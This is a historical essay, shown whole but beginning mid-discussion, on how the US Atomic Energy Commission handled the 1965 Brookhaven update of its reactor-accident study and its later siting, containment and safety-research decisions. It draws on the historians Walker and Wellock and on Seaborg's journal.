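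In December 1964, the Brookhaven experts indicated that the upper-limit consequences would be "forty to one hundred times worse" than in the 1957 study. This is the hardest statement to reconcile with the others. Forty times the 1957 maximum would mean 136,000 deaths and $280 billion in damage. A hundred times would mean 340,000 deaths and $700 billion, slightly more than US economic output in 1964. The figures Brookhaven reached were 13 times the 1957 maximum for deaths and 2.4 times for damage, so the phrase is a poor summary of the results, though it is sound evidence of what AEC officials heard at the meeting. The experts may have been giving a provisional impression a month before they finished the draft, or they may have meant something else, such as long-lived contamination, for which the caesium arithmetic allows a much larger factor. Walker does not say which quantity they meant.

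### The argument over safeguards

Brookhaven and the AEC disagreed about the ground rules almost from the start. Downes's team refused to estimate the probability of an accident, because they lacked the expertise and nobody had enough reliable data. They also made no allowance for the engineered safeguards. AEC officials replied that a new report on those terms would be pointless. Their complaint was reasonable, because companies had been adding safety equipment since 1957, and the update would not show what that equipment could do or how often it might fail.

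The officials suggested several recent improvements and experiments that might justify a milder estimate. Downes answered that their effects were unproven or too small to matter, or that the equipment might be defective. The containment, for example, would keep the radioactive material inside if it worked as designed, but he said that something could well break it open, and a major accident could then have very serious results. A containment that usually holds makes large releases less frequent but does not make them smaller when it fails, so its value could appear only in an estimate of probability, which Brookhaven had declined to make.

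William Cottrell had a better technical case because he had evidence about the size of the release. He coordinated the Nuclear Safety Program at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an AEC laboratory in Tennessee, where his group had measured how fission products escape from a reactor. If some of the material stays in the melted fuel or settles on pipes and walls, less can reach the air, even through a large hole. Cottrell told Downes that he was "singularly disappointed" that Brookhaven had not used these experiments, which he believed would significantly reduce the calculated consequences. Downes said at the December meeting that he knew of no data, including recent experimental results, that made a substantial difference. Walker gives no measurements from either side, so readers cannot tell from his account who was right.

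Stanley Szawlewicz was chief of the research and development branch in the Division of Reactor Development, the office that promoted civilian reactors. He feared that the coal lobby and opponents of particular reactor sites would quote the worst case and ignore any statement that it was incredible. He suggested that Brookhaven instead study "reasonable accidents that are still considered incredible by most standards". The steering committee and the Brookhaven scientists never seriously considered the idea. Walker thinks they may have found it contradictory, or too obvious a departure from the 1957 method.

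Szawlewicz's proposal would also have defeated the purpose of the study. Congress wanted to know how large a loss the insurance might have to cover. If Brookhaven had assumed that the safeguards worked and the containment held, it would have found very little damage outside the plant, and the AEC would have had trouble explaining why reactor owners needed government insurance.

Officials from Szawlewicz's division and safety experts at Oak Ridge and the Idaho test station informally agreed to try to limit the harm they expected from the report. They would try to persuade the steering committee to move the assumptions in a more "reasonable direction", and they would look for data that might soften the estimates. The division controlled most of the AEC's safety research, so the regulators were relying for contrary evidence on an office with a strong interest in the answer. The Oak Ridge experiments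 could still be right, and Cottrell's point about releases deserved a proper test. But along with the technical argument, his letter to Downes included a warning that the study would be "quite detrimental" to the use of nuclear science.

Some members of the committee noticed the pressure. David Okrent, the ACRS representative, complained that his colleagues seemed "unhappy with the catastrophic results" and secretly hoped that another group would "supply optimistic probabilities". Beck agreed that the committee could not ignore the results just because they were unpleasant. One of the Brookhaven scientists said "the numbers look pretty bad" unless someone found a mechanism that made the assumptions impossible, and he left that to the critics.

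Events soon supported Downes's doubts about containment. Safety reviewers had tended to treat a core melt and a break in the containment as independent events, which made the combination seem extremely unlikely. In 1966, Wellock recounts, experts reviewing large new reactors for the Dresden and Indian Point sites recognised that a molten core might have enough energy to melt through the pressure vessel and breach the containment. In a large plant, the first failure could cause the second. This made the hole Brookhaven had assumed in the containment much less arbitrary than its critics had supposed, though it did not confirm the $17 billion estimate or show that every safeguard would fail.

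Downes did not think his results were a case against nuclear power. In January 1965 he and Beck discussed the drafts with the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association. Its chairman, Harold Vann, asked whether the findings meant that companies should build no more reactors. Downes said no. The Brookhaven team had concluded that "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards". On that view, the most important fact about a large reactor was the reliability of its safeguards, and the AEC had to look outside Brookhaven for an estimate of it.

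### One in 500

Beck had turned to the Planning Research Corporation, a consulting firm that was already developing ways to judge probability for other AEC projects. Its analysts started with the operating record of the various types of reactors in the United States, which by then totaled 1,500 reactor-years. From this, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year.

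The figure follows from a record with no catastrophes in it. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe in one reactor-year. If p is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^1,500, which is very close to e^(−1,500p). The analyst looks for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

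e^(−1,500p) = 0.05, so 1,500p = 3.0 and p = 3/1,500 = 1/500.

Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. If the probability were higher than one in 500, a record this long without an event would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

The limit depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The core of the EBR-I reactor had partly melted in 1955, and an explosion in a small army reactor in Idaho had killed three operators in 1961. The calculation must have excluded both, because a single event in 1,500 reactor-years would have raised the limit to about one in 316. It also assumes that a small research reactor and a large power plant have the same chance of a catastrophe. Few of the 1,500 reactor-years can have come from large commercial plants, since only three operating commercial plants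 were bigger than the reactor in WASH-740.

Wellock points out that at a probability of one in 500, a country with 1,000 reactors would have an average of two catastrophes a year. The analysts wrote that if the probability were that high, "there would be serious reservations about the safety of nuclear reactors". But one in 500 was a ceiling, and they believed the true value was lower. If the true probability had been one in 10,000, the chance of a clean record would have been 86 per cent. At one in a billion it would have been practically 100 per cent. The record of 1,500 years without a catastrophe therefore gave little basis for choosing between those two probabilities, though one is 100,000 times the other.

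More operating experience would lower the upper limit on the probability only slowly. To show by the same method that the probability was below one in a million, the AEC would have needed three million reactor-years without a catastrophe, equivalent to 1,000 reactors running for 3,000 years.

### The estimates from judgement

Planning Research Corporation also tried a second approach, which according to Wellock combined expert judgement, data on equipment failures and block diagrams showing how the parts of a system depend on one another. He reports that it produced accident probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year, or from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion. Even at the highest probability, he remarks, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident.

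Walker gives a different figure, quoting a discussion of probability that Beck drafted for the update. Beck wrote that the firm's "quasi-probabilities", based on the "expert judgment of knowledgeable persons", indicated that the chance of a disaster was perhaps as low as one in a billion per reactor-year, which is inside Wellock's range, near its upper end. The two historians may be describing different documents, since Beck had a draft to discuss with the industry in January 1965, while Wellock cites a report by R. J. Mulvihill of Planning Research Corporation dated 21 March. They also leave different impressions of how the regulators received the estimates, because Wellock says the staff found them useless, but Beck, the senior technical man on that staff, put them in his draft.

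Multiplying probabilities can produce such tiny numbers. Suppose that a catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail, and that each fails once in 10,000 times. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together once in 10¹⁶ times. But a fire that burns through all their cables, or a manufacturing fault that they share, could disable all four at once. If a shared cause like these does so once in 100,000 times, the combined failure is 100 billion times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent. An estimate of 10⁻¹⁶ therefore depends mostly on the assumption of independence, and nobody in 1965 had data that could support that assumption.

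An accident causing Brookhaven's $17 billion in damage would cost an average of $34 million per reactor-year at the estimate of one in 500, far more than any power company could have paid in premiums, but only $17 at the estimate of one in a billion. Brookhaven's critics were right that the damage figure alone was a poor measure of risk, but the AEC had no reliable probability to go with it. Wellock reports that the AEC's 1974 draft of WASH-1400 put the overall chance of an accident at one in 17,000. That figure covered meltdowns in general, most of which would do far less harm than Brookhaven's worst case, so it is not a direct check on either of the 1965 estimates.

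The firm kept working on the problem, and the AEC later issued two volumes by Mulvihill (1966), *Probabilistic methodology for safety analysis of nuclear power reactors*, as one of its research reports. Meanwhile, Beck had to write the update's probability section with the information he had. He admitted that the data were too limited to turn the impressions of 1957 into reliable numbers, but argued that better knowledge, new safeguards and more operating experience had made a catastrophe much less likely. He also recorded hundreds of minor incidents at reactors over the previous seven years. In several cases, inspectors or operators had found cracks and corrosion in pressure vessels, control rods, pipes and valves that could have led to serious accidents.

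## How the Commission decided not to publish, December 1964 to October 1965

Clifford Beck had to give the Joint Committee an answer about reactor accidents before it considered renewing the Price-Anderson Act, and by December 1964 every answer looked harmful. Brookhaven's worst case would help the coal lobby and residents fighting new plants, while a milder estimate would weaken the argument for government insurance. Beck could have justified both the reactors and the insurance by proving that catastrophes were possible but extremely rare, but he had no such proof.

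The AEC feared opposition from residents because of recent licensing disputes over plants proposed for Ravenswood, in New York City, and for Bodega Bay and Malibu, on the California coast. Walker (1992) points out in *Containing the Atom* that opponents of those plants had rarely mentioned the 1957 study, even though the AEC had published it. Officials nevertheless expected critics to use the new figures.

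### Beck's plan for two reports

Beck told the meeting of 16 December that the damage figures would be higher than in 1957, and that Congress needed some estimate of the worst accident before it could extend the law. He said the main question was how to present the information, and proposed two reports. The first, of fifteen to twenty pages, would give the conclusions in general terms, including that an accident could do more harm than Brookhaven had estimated in 1957, but would leave out all the damage figures. The second, several months later, would contain the data and calculations without relating them to liability.

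To renew the Price-Anderson Act, Congress needed only a comparison with the 1957 estimates. If the AEC reported no reason to lower them, Beck said, "then Price-Anderson will probably be continued". A damage figure in the billions of dollars was more likely to alarm the public, and under Beck's plan it would appear in a later report, perhaps after Congress had voted. Beck denied that he wanted to hide anything and said that the AEC should make both reports public. Some of the AEC and Brookhaven staff seemed uneasy, but they agreed to try the plan.

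Brookhaven wrote its January draft on these lines. The scientists saw no grounds for expecting less damage than had been estimated in 1957, and said that "conceivably the damages could be substantially greater". Walker considers this so understated as to be misleading. The scientists had already calculated a large increase and were saving the figure for the second document.

### The industry reads the drafts

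Beck, a senior regulator, next sent the drafts on probability and consequences to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an association of the companies he regulated. Officials at Brookhaven and the AEC, especially in the Division of Reactor Development, hoped industry experts would know of something to soften the results. When Beck met the committee in January, he asked whether the drafts had missed important data, which was a normal request for technical review. He also asked whether the AEC should publish the results in detail or as "abbreviated summary statements", in effect asking the industry how much to tell the public about the hazards of its plants.

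The committee wanted a few phrases saying that an accident in which every safeguard failed would be "considerably worse" than the 1957 study had estimated. Beck doubted that the AEC could get away with saying so little, because too many people knew that Brookhaven had done a long and detailed review.

Harold Vann, the committee's chairman, tried again in a letter of 25 February. He questioned the purpose of a report whose assumptions "depart so far from reality as to make the analytical results meaningless". He wanted the ACRS, the regulatory staff or the AEC's safety contractors to re-examine the work. In the meantime, he suggested, the AEC could tell the Joint Committee that the update was not finished, and perhaps that the consequences appeared to be "somewhat greater". His request for more review was reasonable, since nobody had settled Oak Ridge's complaint that Brookhaven had ignored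 its experiments. But his interim statement would also have let the AEC complete the renewal hearings without giving a figure.

Many delegates to a meeting of the American Nuclear Society that month wanted the AEC to abandon the revision. They complained that people had quoted the 1957 report out of context more often than in context, which had done "untold harm". Walker cites the 25 February issue of the trade newsletter *Nucleonics Week* for these objections, so the nuclear press was already writing about the revision by then.

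### The commissioners learn of the problem

The five commissioners did not learn how the revision was going, or what trouble it was causing, until Beck briefed them on 17 March. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who had chaired the AEC since 1961, kept a daily record of his work. His *Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg* (1989) reproduces the secretary's list of decisions from that afternoon. The commissioners approved the AEC's own study of the Price-Anderson Act, in which the staff recommended extending the law. Under the next item, "Briefing on Special Report", they told the staff to revise a draft letter to the Joint Committee and agreed to discuss the matter with the Atomic Industrial Forum on 2 April.

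In his own entry for the day, Seaborg mentioned the snow and a contract at the Hanford plant, but not the briefing. Six days later he sent President Lyndon Johnson his regular report on atomic energy. It had nine items, including one about an exhibition in El Salvador, but none about the accident study.

According to Walker, the commissioners feared that Brookhaven's worst case would seriously slow the growth of nuclear power, and that losing the insurance law might do as much harm. They also realised that people outside the AEC and Brookhaven knew about the drafts. They were inclined to send a short letter, as Vann had suggested. In the version Beck had prepared, he called a severe accident "highly improbable" and added that the damage "would not be less, and under some circumstances could be substantially more" than in the 1957 study.

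### Palfrey's case for publishing

One commissioner, John Palfrey, had second thoughts, and on 25 March he urged his colleagues to publish the revision. Palfrey had worked on the AEC's legal staff from 1947 to 1950 and then taught law at Columbia University. He had also co-directed the committee whose influential 1956 report for the Atomic Industrial Forum argued for government accident insurance, so he was not hostile to the industry or to the Price-Anderson Act.

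Palfrey connected the study to the question of whether the Commission should license reactors in or near large cities. He argued that by considering such sites, the AEC was assuming that engineered safeguards were reliable, yet it was also telling Congress that companies still needed government insurance. Together, the two positions implied that the risk of catastrophe was "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the firms that built and ran the reactors to bear. He added that if the AEC also delayed, rewrote or withheld the Brookhaven reports, "we will look still worse".

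The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since even a very unlikely accident could ruin a company, and a city might accept the same small risk in return for electricity. But people can judge that trade only if they know how large the loss could be and how likely it is. Under the plan Palfrey opposed, residents would have known neither, while carrying a risk that reactor owners had refused to carry without government help. The owners' association, which had read the drafts, would have known more about the risk than the residents did.

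### From two reports to two pages

Beck told his steering committee on 21 April that the Commission was considering two ways to reply to Congress. The "Short Form" was a brief letter from Brookhaven to the AEC describing the findings in general terms, together with Beck's draft letter to the Joint Committee. The "Long Form" included the full text of Beck's draft on probability and Brookhaven's draft on consequences. Even the Long Form left out the damage estimates, but it would have given Congress the assumptions behind the accident, the finding that its probability was at most one in 500 per reactor-year, and Beck's account of cracks and corrosion in working reactors.

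The Commission rejected both forms and settled on a two-page letter that contained less than the Short Form. Seaborg went over a draft with Chet Holifield, who now chaired the Joint Committee and whose question had started the study. Holifield approved, and Seaborg sent a slightly revised version on 18 June.

| Date | Proposal | What outsiders would receive | Damage estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 1964 | Beck's two reports | A general summary, then a detailed report some months later | In the second report only |
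| 25 February 1965 | Vann's suggestion | A brief statement that the update was incomplete | None |
| 21 April 1965 | Long Form | The full drafts on probability and consequences | None |
| 21 April 1965 | Short Form | Two brief letters | None |
| 18 June 1965 | Seaborg's letter, which he sent | Two pages | None |

Seaborg stressed in the letter that a catastrophe was very unlikely, though he could not call the likelihood "nonexistent". He wrote that major accidents had become "still more remote" but that their consequences could be "substantially more" than those in the 1957 study. He concluded that these answers "accentuate the need for Price-Anderson extension".

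The reassuring part of that conclusion, that an accident was unlikely, had the weaker support. Brookhaven had calculated the consequences, but the AEC had only the one-in-500 ceiling and expert opinion for the likelihood. Members of the Joint Committee could not have seen this difference without the drafts, which the AEC did not send.

The industry was growing quickly, which helps to explain the caution. Two days before he sent the letter, Seaborg told President Johnson in a note that about twenty power companies were actively considering large nuclear plants and that several were about to announce orders. On 22 June, four days after the letter went out, Ramey testified for a ten-year extension of the insurance law, as did Palfrey, who had accepted the decision not to publish.

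### The truce with the coal lobby

By then the AEC had quieted the critics who worried it most. Coal's supporters could hurt nuclear power by repeating Saylor's question about insurance, and nuclear companies could hurt coal by pointing to its smoke. During an earlier dispute, Chauncey Starr, the president of the reactor company Atomics International, had claimed that a nuclear plant might be 150,000 times safer than a fossil-fuel plant in routine operation.

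On 20 March, three days after Beck's briefing, Seaborg had lunch in Washington with Stephen Dunn and two other representatives of the National Coal Association. He noted that he was trying to stop the association's board from deciding to attack nuclear power publicly. The coal representatives feared that reactors would take more of the electricity market than the AEC was predicting. Seaborg thought he might have persuaded them to wait until the next month's board meeting, and he planned to send them data showing that coal sales would still grow.

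Walker found in the agency's files that the AEC and the coal lobby reached an unwritten understanding that spring. The coal lobby would stop attacking nuclear power over safety, and the AEC would stop attacking coal-fired plants over air pollution. Palfrey argued in May that nobody would gain from a fight in which one side raised pollution and the other raised government subsidy and "risk of atomic catastrophe". The AEC was a public agency with a legal duty to protect health and safety. The agreement, though sensible for two rival industries, meant that the public would hear less about both hazards.

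Walker thinks it is unclear whether the AEC had the accident study in mind when it made the truce with the coal lobby. Seaborg's note on the lunch is about markets and does not mention the study. But the truce made the study easier to withhold, because the lobby was the group most likely to ask awkward questions about it.

The coal industry's witnesses mostly kept their side of the bargain at the June hearings, mentioning the revision of WASH-740 only once, in passing. They attacked the insurance as a "massive subsidy" and objected that accident victims could not sue reactor owners for damage above the limit. Joseph Moody, head of the National Coal Policy Conference, told the committee that appearing before it was among the most enjoyable and least effective things he did.

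The Joint Committee unanimously recommended a ten-year extension in August, and Congress approved it by a large majority soon afterwards. Private insurers had offered to raise their cover by $14 million, but under the new law the government's share would fall by as much as the private share rose, so the total stayed at $560 million. Congress kept this ceiling for another decade without seeing Brookhaven's $17 billion estimate. The estimate might not have changed the result, because members had seen a $7 billion estimate when they adopted the same ceiling in 1957.

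### *Nucleonics*, David Pesonen and *The Nation*

The Commission still had to deal with people who knew that the study existed. In June, Ramey learned that reporters from the trade journal *Nucleonics* "had trapped" Brookhaven scientists into admitting that it existed. He called the editors and persuaded them "not to publish anything regarding the report". Until then, the AEC had only withheld its own documents, not stopped a journal from reporting on them. The commissioners also agreed to tell industry groups that had asked to review the finished study that there would be no final report.

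Beck wrote to the steering committee on 23 June to explain what had happened, because its members had taken no part in the final decision. He described "a long series of complicated maneuvers and negotiations" over wording that everyone in charge would accept, and said that the update remained unfinished.

David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against the Bodega Bay plant, knew that Palfrey had spoken of a new study in a speech to the Atomic Industrial Forum in December 1964. On 14 August 1965 he asked Palfrey for a copy. Palfrey sent him Seaborg's letter of 18 June. Pesonen replied in September that the letter did not seem "entirely responsive", reminded Palfrey of the speech and asked when the public could see the study. On 8 October Palfrey acknowledged that the AEC had reviewed the earlier study, but told him that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

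Ten days later *The Nation* published an article by Pesonen on atomic insurance. He reviewed the 1957 findings, described the industry's objections to publishing new ones, and concluded that the AEC "appears to have abandoned or suppressed the updated report". When the article prompted questions, the AEC repeated what Palfrey had told Pesonen. Walker cites AEC correspondence from those months, including a letter of 29 November from Harold Price, the director of regulation, to Senator Abraham Ribicoff. Pesonen had little means to force the AEC to produce the drafts because there was no freedom-of-information law.

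### What was incomplete and what was false

By the summer of 1965, many people knew that Brookhaven had worked on a new study, including the scientists involved, the ten AEC officials on the steering committee, the commissioners, the industry's reactor safety committee and readers of the nuclear press. Fewer knew the damage estimate, which Brookhaven had left out of the draft that the industry committee read. Walker does not establish whether Holifield knew the estimate when he approved the letter. Even with the chairman's consent, a letter that hid most of the work hardly met the AEC's legal duty to keep the whole Joint Committee informed.

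The AEC's statements to outsiders were mostly incomplete rather than false. Seaborg's statement about consequences was accurate. Beck could fairly say that the update was not complete, since the Commission had decided not to have the drafts turned into a final report, but the drafts had been largely ready since March.

Palfrey's reply of 8 October comes closest to a falsehood, because it is true only if "report" means a finished and approved document. Pesonen had asked about a study that Palfrey himself had announced, and Palfrey knew that the AEC had drafts on both probability and consequences. Anyone reading the reply would have concluded that there was nothing to ask for. The AEC had treated the study as an unpublished document in June, but by October it was in effect denying that the study existed.

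The study was never classified, and nothing in Walker's account suggests that anyone proposed to classify it. Beck had given the drafts to engineers from private companies, and Palfrey had mentioned the project in a speech. In the letters, memos and minutes that Walker quotes, officials worried about public acceptance of nuclear power, the coal lobby, opponents of reactor sites and the insurance law, but none argued that publication would help a foreign enemy. Renewing the insurance law, the Price-Anderson Act, was partly a promotional matter for the agency. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Major Activities in the Atomic Energy Programs* (1966), its annual report for 1965, covers the Act in a part headed "Developmental and Promotional Activities". The heading alone is weak evidence, since the same part also covers a study of the regulatory programme.

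### Three judgements of the decision

Walker, though a historian on the staff of the AEC's successor, is critical of the decision. He finds the AEC's fears understandable and thinks it had sound reasons to expect opponents to use the figures to alarm people. He calls the decision to suppress them "probably inevitable", but also "inept as well as ill-advised". He argues that because many people already knew about the study, the AEC risked having to explain it later in worse circumstances, and that it gave its opponents an emotional issue. He concludes more broadly that "the agency's commitment to nuclear development compromised the integrity of its regulatory program".

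He also argues that little of scientific value was lost. Brookhaven had used better computer methods to study how fission products escape and spread, but had made no breakthrough. The main result was that a large reactor could cause a worse accident than a small one if all its safety systems failed, which was obvious. This is a good answer to the charge that the AEC deprived engineers of vital knowledge about reactor safety.

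It is a weaker answer for everyone else. A member of Congress setting an insurance limit, or a family living near a proposed city reactor, needed to know how large the loss could be, whether or not the calculation was original. They might have learned even more from the probability work, which showed how little evidence the AEC had for calling a severe accident very unlikely.

In *The cult of the atom*, Daniel Ford, a former executive director of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned on reactor safety, criticizes the AEC's whole record more harshly. He accuses senior officials of "suppressing the alarming reports and pressuring the authors to keep quiet" while they licensed ever larger plants and reassured the public. He calls this a cover-up and bases his account on documents from hundreds of freedom-of-information requests. *Bureaucratic Blindness*, a review of the book in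 The Harvard Crimson, calls Ford "undoubtedly biased" against nuclear power but finds his evidence overwhelming.

The accusation of suppression fits what happened in 1965, though the claim that officials silenced Brookhaven's scientists fits less well. The scientists chose to leave out the deaths and injuries. Walker records pressure on their assumptions and on the editors of *Nucleonics*, but describes no order to the scientists to keep quiet. He does use the phrase "covering up" for the AEC's handling of the worst-case estimates, so he and Ford agree that the AEC concealed something in this episode. They differ more over motive and importance, since Walker sees officials protecting a technology they thought safe, and Ford sees them gambling that scientists would solve its dangers in time.

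Wellock puts more weight on the failure to estimate probability and writes that the flawed results "doomed" the update. This is compatible with Walker's account, because a believable low probability would have made the damage figures much easier to publish. Wellock also calls the update unreleased but "not secret". That is true of the project, which had never been classified and which the nuclear industry knew about. The phrase doesn't fit the $17 billion estimate, which the AEC kept from the public until 1973, or Palfrey's answer when Pesonen asked to see the study.

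## How the development side shaped safety rules and research, 1963 to 1973

In October 1964, two months before Clifford Beck proposed to divide the Brookhaven update into two reports, the AEC's regulatory staff rejected a plant that the agency had been citing to Congress as a sign of progress. The decision is good evidence that safety did not always give way to promotion inside the AEC. The development division had more influence over work that outsiders rarely saw, such as drafting general rules and dividing the research budget.

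### Bodega Head and Malibu

The Pacific Gas and Electric Company wanted to build a 325-megawatt plant at Bodega Head, a headland about fifty miles north-west of San Francisco. The site was beside the San Andreas fault zone, the source of the 1906 earthquake. AEC guidelines called for at least a quarter of a mile (1,320 feet) between a reactor and an active fault, and David Pesonen, who led the opposition, put the distance at 1,000 feet. Engineers could design a plant to withstand shaking, but they had no reliable way to protect it if the ground moved along a fault beneath it.

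The regulatory staff and the ACRS gave preliminary approval in the spring of 1963, subject to what the excavation revealed. A few months later a government geologist and one of the company's own consultants found a fault running through the bedrock of the reactor pit. The US Geological Survey could not tell whether the fault was active, but its experts thought an earthquake might shift the ground by as much as three feet. The company then proposed to set the reactor on a bed of special sand, with three feet of clearance around it.

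The ACRS accepted this design in October 1964, but the regulatory staff rejected it because nobody could test it. The staff did not want a large reactor to be "a pioneering construction effort based on unverified engineering principles". The company withdrew within days, after spending $4 million and digging a hole 73 feet deep. Walker describes no attempt by the AEC's promotional offices to reverse the decision, though he says they were more suspicious of the staff afterwards.

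The Survey's senior seismologist, Jerry Eaton, had argued that because nobody could prove the worst would not happen at Bodega Head, planners had to accept that it might. Kenneth Downes applied much the same rule at Brookhaven, and AEC officials thought it unreasonable. But Brookhaven's damage figures had a wider effect than a decision against one site, because they applied to every large reactor.

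The regulatory staff were less cautious about a 490-megawatt plant that the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power planned in a canyon at Malibu. Two Geological Survey investigators rated the probability of ground movement there as "very low". The regulatory staff urged the Survey to write "negligible" instead, because they thought "very low" sounded too much like the Survey's language about Bodega Head, where they understood the danger to be greater. Survey officials agreed to the change, although the investigators had reservations.

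Opponents brought up the change at the public hearings, which lasted 41 days. They also called Barclay Kamb, a geologist at the California Institute of Technology, who thought major ground movement at or near the site was likely. In July 1966 the three-member licensing board that heard the evidence ruled that the utility must redesign the plant to withstand such movement. The utility was willing to comply, but the regulatory staff appealed, arguing that the ground had not moved for at least 10,000 years. The commissioners upheld the board in March 1967, and the utility abandoned the project three years later. Walker points out that reactor orders were booming when the commissioners ruled, so they had little reason to worry about the effect on the development programme.

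Both projects had met organised opposition and dissenting experts. A plant at San Onofre, on a Marine Corps base farther down the coast, met almost none. Descriptions of its geology resembled those of Malibu, but nobody in the proceedings raised ground movement, and the plant got its permit easily. AEC reviewers could be strict, but they were more likely to examine an earthquake risk closely when outsiders pressed them to.

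### The siting rules

The regulatory staff had more trouble winning general rules than blocking a single plant. After the dispute over the Ravenswood reactor in New York City, they asked the commissioners to ban nuclear plants from large cities. The commissioners, the ACRS and the Division of Reactor Development all opposed a ban. Walker finds that they did so mainly because they feared it would discourage the growth of nuclear power. The staff instead compared the population around each proposed site with the populations around Indian Point, north of New York, and Zion, between Chicago and Milwaukee. Companies gradually stopped asking for city sites, so the staff got most of what they wanted without a ban.

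The earthquake criteria are a clearer case of influence from the development side. In November 1966 the regulatory staff drafted guidelines that began by prohibiting any reactor within an active earthquake zone or less than about a quarter of a mile from one. A fault would count as inactive if it had not moved for 10,000 years. After talks with the ACRS and other agencies, the staff made the test stricter. A fault would count as active if it had moved once in the past 35,000 years or at least twice in the past 500,000, or if it met any of several other conditions.

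Milton Shaw objected to the draft because he and his staff feared it would rule out many sites and impose unreasonable costs. Shaw ran the development division, by then renamed the Division of Reactor Development and Technology, and had earlier worked for Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the navy's nuclear fleet. The division also wanted to protect its own projects, especially a combined power and desalting plant that the AEC wanted to support on an artificial island off Los Angeles.

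The regulatory staff finished a new version of the guidelines in January 1969, after long discussions with Shaw's division. The test was now whether a geological structure was "capable" of moving the ground surface. The staff kept the earlier draft's signs of an active fault, but a structure that showed one of them was no longer automatically unacceptable. They also removed the flat ban on building a reactor over an active fault, though the remaining provisions made such a plant very unlikely. Shaw's division was satisfied. Industry representatives still thought the guidelines vague and expensive, and the AEC did not add them to its regulations until 1973.

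Flexibility had technical grounds, since geologists could not draw a sharp line between active and inactive faults, and the ACRS itself had worried in 1964 that the controversies might lead to excessive caution. But Shaw objected to lost sites and cost, and the regulators changed their text until his division accepted it. Walker does not identify any plant that the AEC approved because of the looser wording. Geologists later found a large fault about two miles offshore from Diablo Canyon, but the reactors there had their construction permits by 1970, before the criteria took effect.

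### A melted core and the containment

The 1966 finding that a melted core could break through the containment came out of two permit reviews. Manufacturers had made reactors much larger without enlarging the containment in proportion. That June, ACRS members reviewing a third reactor at Dresden and a second at Indian Point asked the companies what a melted core would do, and got no satisfactory answer. The core might melt through the vessel and the concrete floor, which engineers called the China syndrome because the core would be heading into the earth. The molten fuel might also cause a steam explosion if it fell into water.

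General Electric offered to improve the emergency cooling at Dresden. Westinghouse offered the same at Indian Point and also proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the reactor vessel, though it did not consider the device a proven safeguard. Both companies relied on preventing a core melt, and neither could show that its plant would survive one.

The ACRS decided to approve the two plants and send the AEC a strongly worded letter. In the draft, its members asked for more reliable emergency cooling and for designs that could withstand a melted core if the cooling failed, and they wanted both well advanced within two years. On 8 September the commissioners asked the committee to withhold the letter. They and their staff said research was already under way, and worried that the letter "might lead to misunderstanding by the public". Seaborg also feared it would harm the industry. He offered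 to appoint a task force instead, and the ACRS agreed, although some members protested that they had linked their approval of the plants to sending the letter.

The regulatory staff and the ACRS had an ordinary technical disagreement about how urgent the problem was. The staff thought a core melt with failed cooling was extremely unlikely and preferred to work on preventing it. The commissioners, however, asked for the letter to be withheld mainly because they were concerned about how the public and the industry would react, as they had been with the Brookhaven update the year before. The AEC did not always withhold such warnings. In November 1965 the ACRS had warned that a reactor's steel vessel might burst, and the AEC published that letter with a reassuring statement attached. The regulatory staff then wrote tougher guidelines for making and inspecting the vessels, over the industry's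 objections.

William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge, led the task force on core melting. Six of its other members came from industry and five from national laboratories and research institutes. Ergen told the ACRS that this membership could make the report "too optimistic". He and a minority of the members considered issuing a dissent until their colleagues agreed to revisions. The AEC had asked for the report in two months, but the group needed a year.

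In its October 1967 report, the task force conceded that containment might fail within hours or days if the core melted. But it concluded that companies could place "sufficient reliance" on emergency cooling to prevent a melt, and recommended only a small effort on designs to cope with one. The regulatory staff found this too optimistic because the test data were inadequate. The ACRS complained that the task force had said little about better designs, which had been the committee's original concern.

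The task force had put more emphasis on how unlikely severe accidents were, at the AEC's request. The agency published the report, which it had not done with the Brookhaven update, but announced it in a press release that gave no indication of the findings. It also withdrew the report's WASH number, which made copies harder to get.

General Electric wanted to go further and relax the containment requirements in return for better emergency cooling. Wellock reports that Beck refused because he wanted different kinds of defence that worked independently. The AEC did soften one draft rule. In 1965 its staff had proposed that containment must hold even if emergency cooling failed completely, but in 1967 they asked only for a "substantial margin". Walker attributes weaker wording on this point to the lack of any existing design that could meet the stricter demand. The AEC was therefore licensing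 large reactors that could not meet the standard its staff had first proposed.

### The research budget

Emergency cooling was now the main defence against a catastrophe, so the AEC needed to know that it worked. The agency was already building a 50-megawatt test reactor in Idaho for its Loss-of-Fluid Tests (LOFT) programme. Researchers had planned to drain the reactor's cooling water and let the core melt. In 1967 the AEC changed the aim to testing whether emergency cooling could prevent a melt. The regulatory staff and Shaw's division both thought this change essential. But the regulatory staff and the ACRS also wanted a study of designs that could survive a melted core, and Walker writes that Shaw and his staff ignored their appeals.

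The LOFT programme fell far behind schedule. In 1963 the AEC had hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965, but by early 1970 Shaw's division did not expect the main nuclear tests to begin until late 1974. The new aim required a redesign that almost stopped construction for two years. Phillips Petroleum, the contractor, managed the work badly, and Shaw delayed it further by insisting on the strict quality standards he wanted for commercial plants. His argument was reasonable, since a faulty part could spoil an experiment. Phillips answered that the AEC was building this reactor specifically to put it through an accident.

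Safety research was also short of money. The Budget Bureau, which controlled federal spending requests, asked why the research should keep growing when the AEC was already licensing plants it considered safe. The AEC replied that construction permits did not allow plants to operate, and that many safety questions remained. It kept its budget but did not get the increases it wanted.

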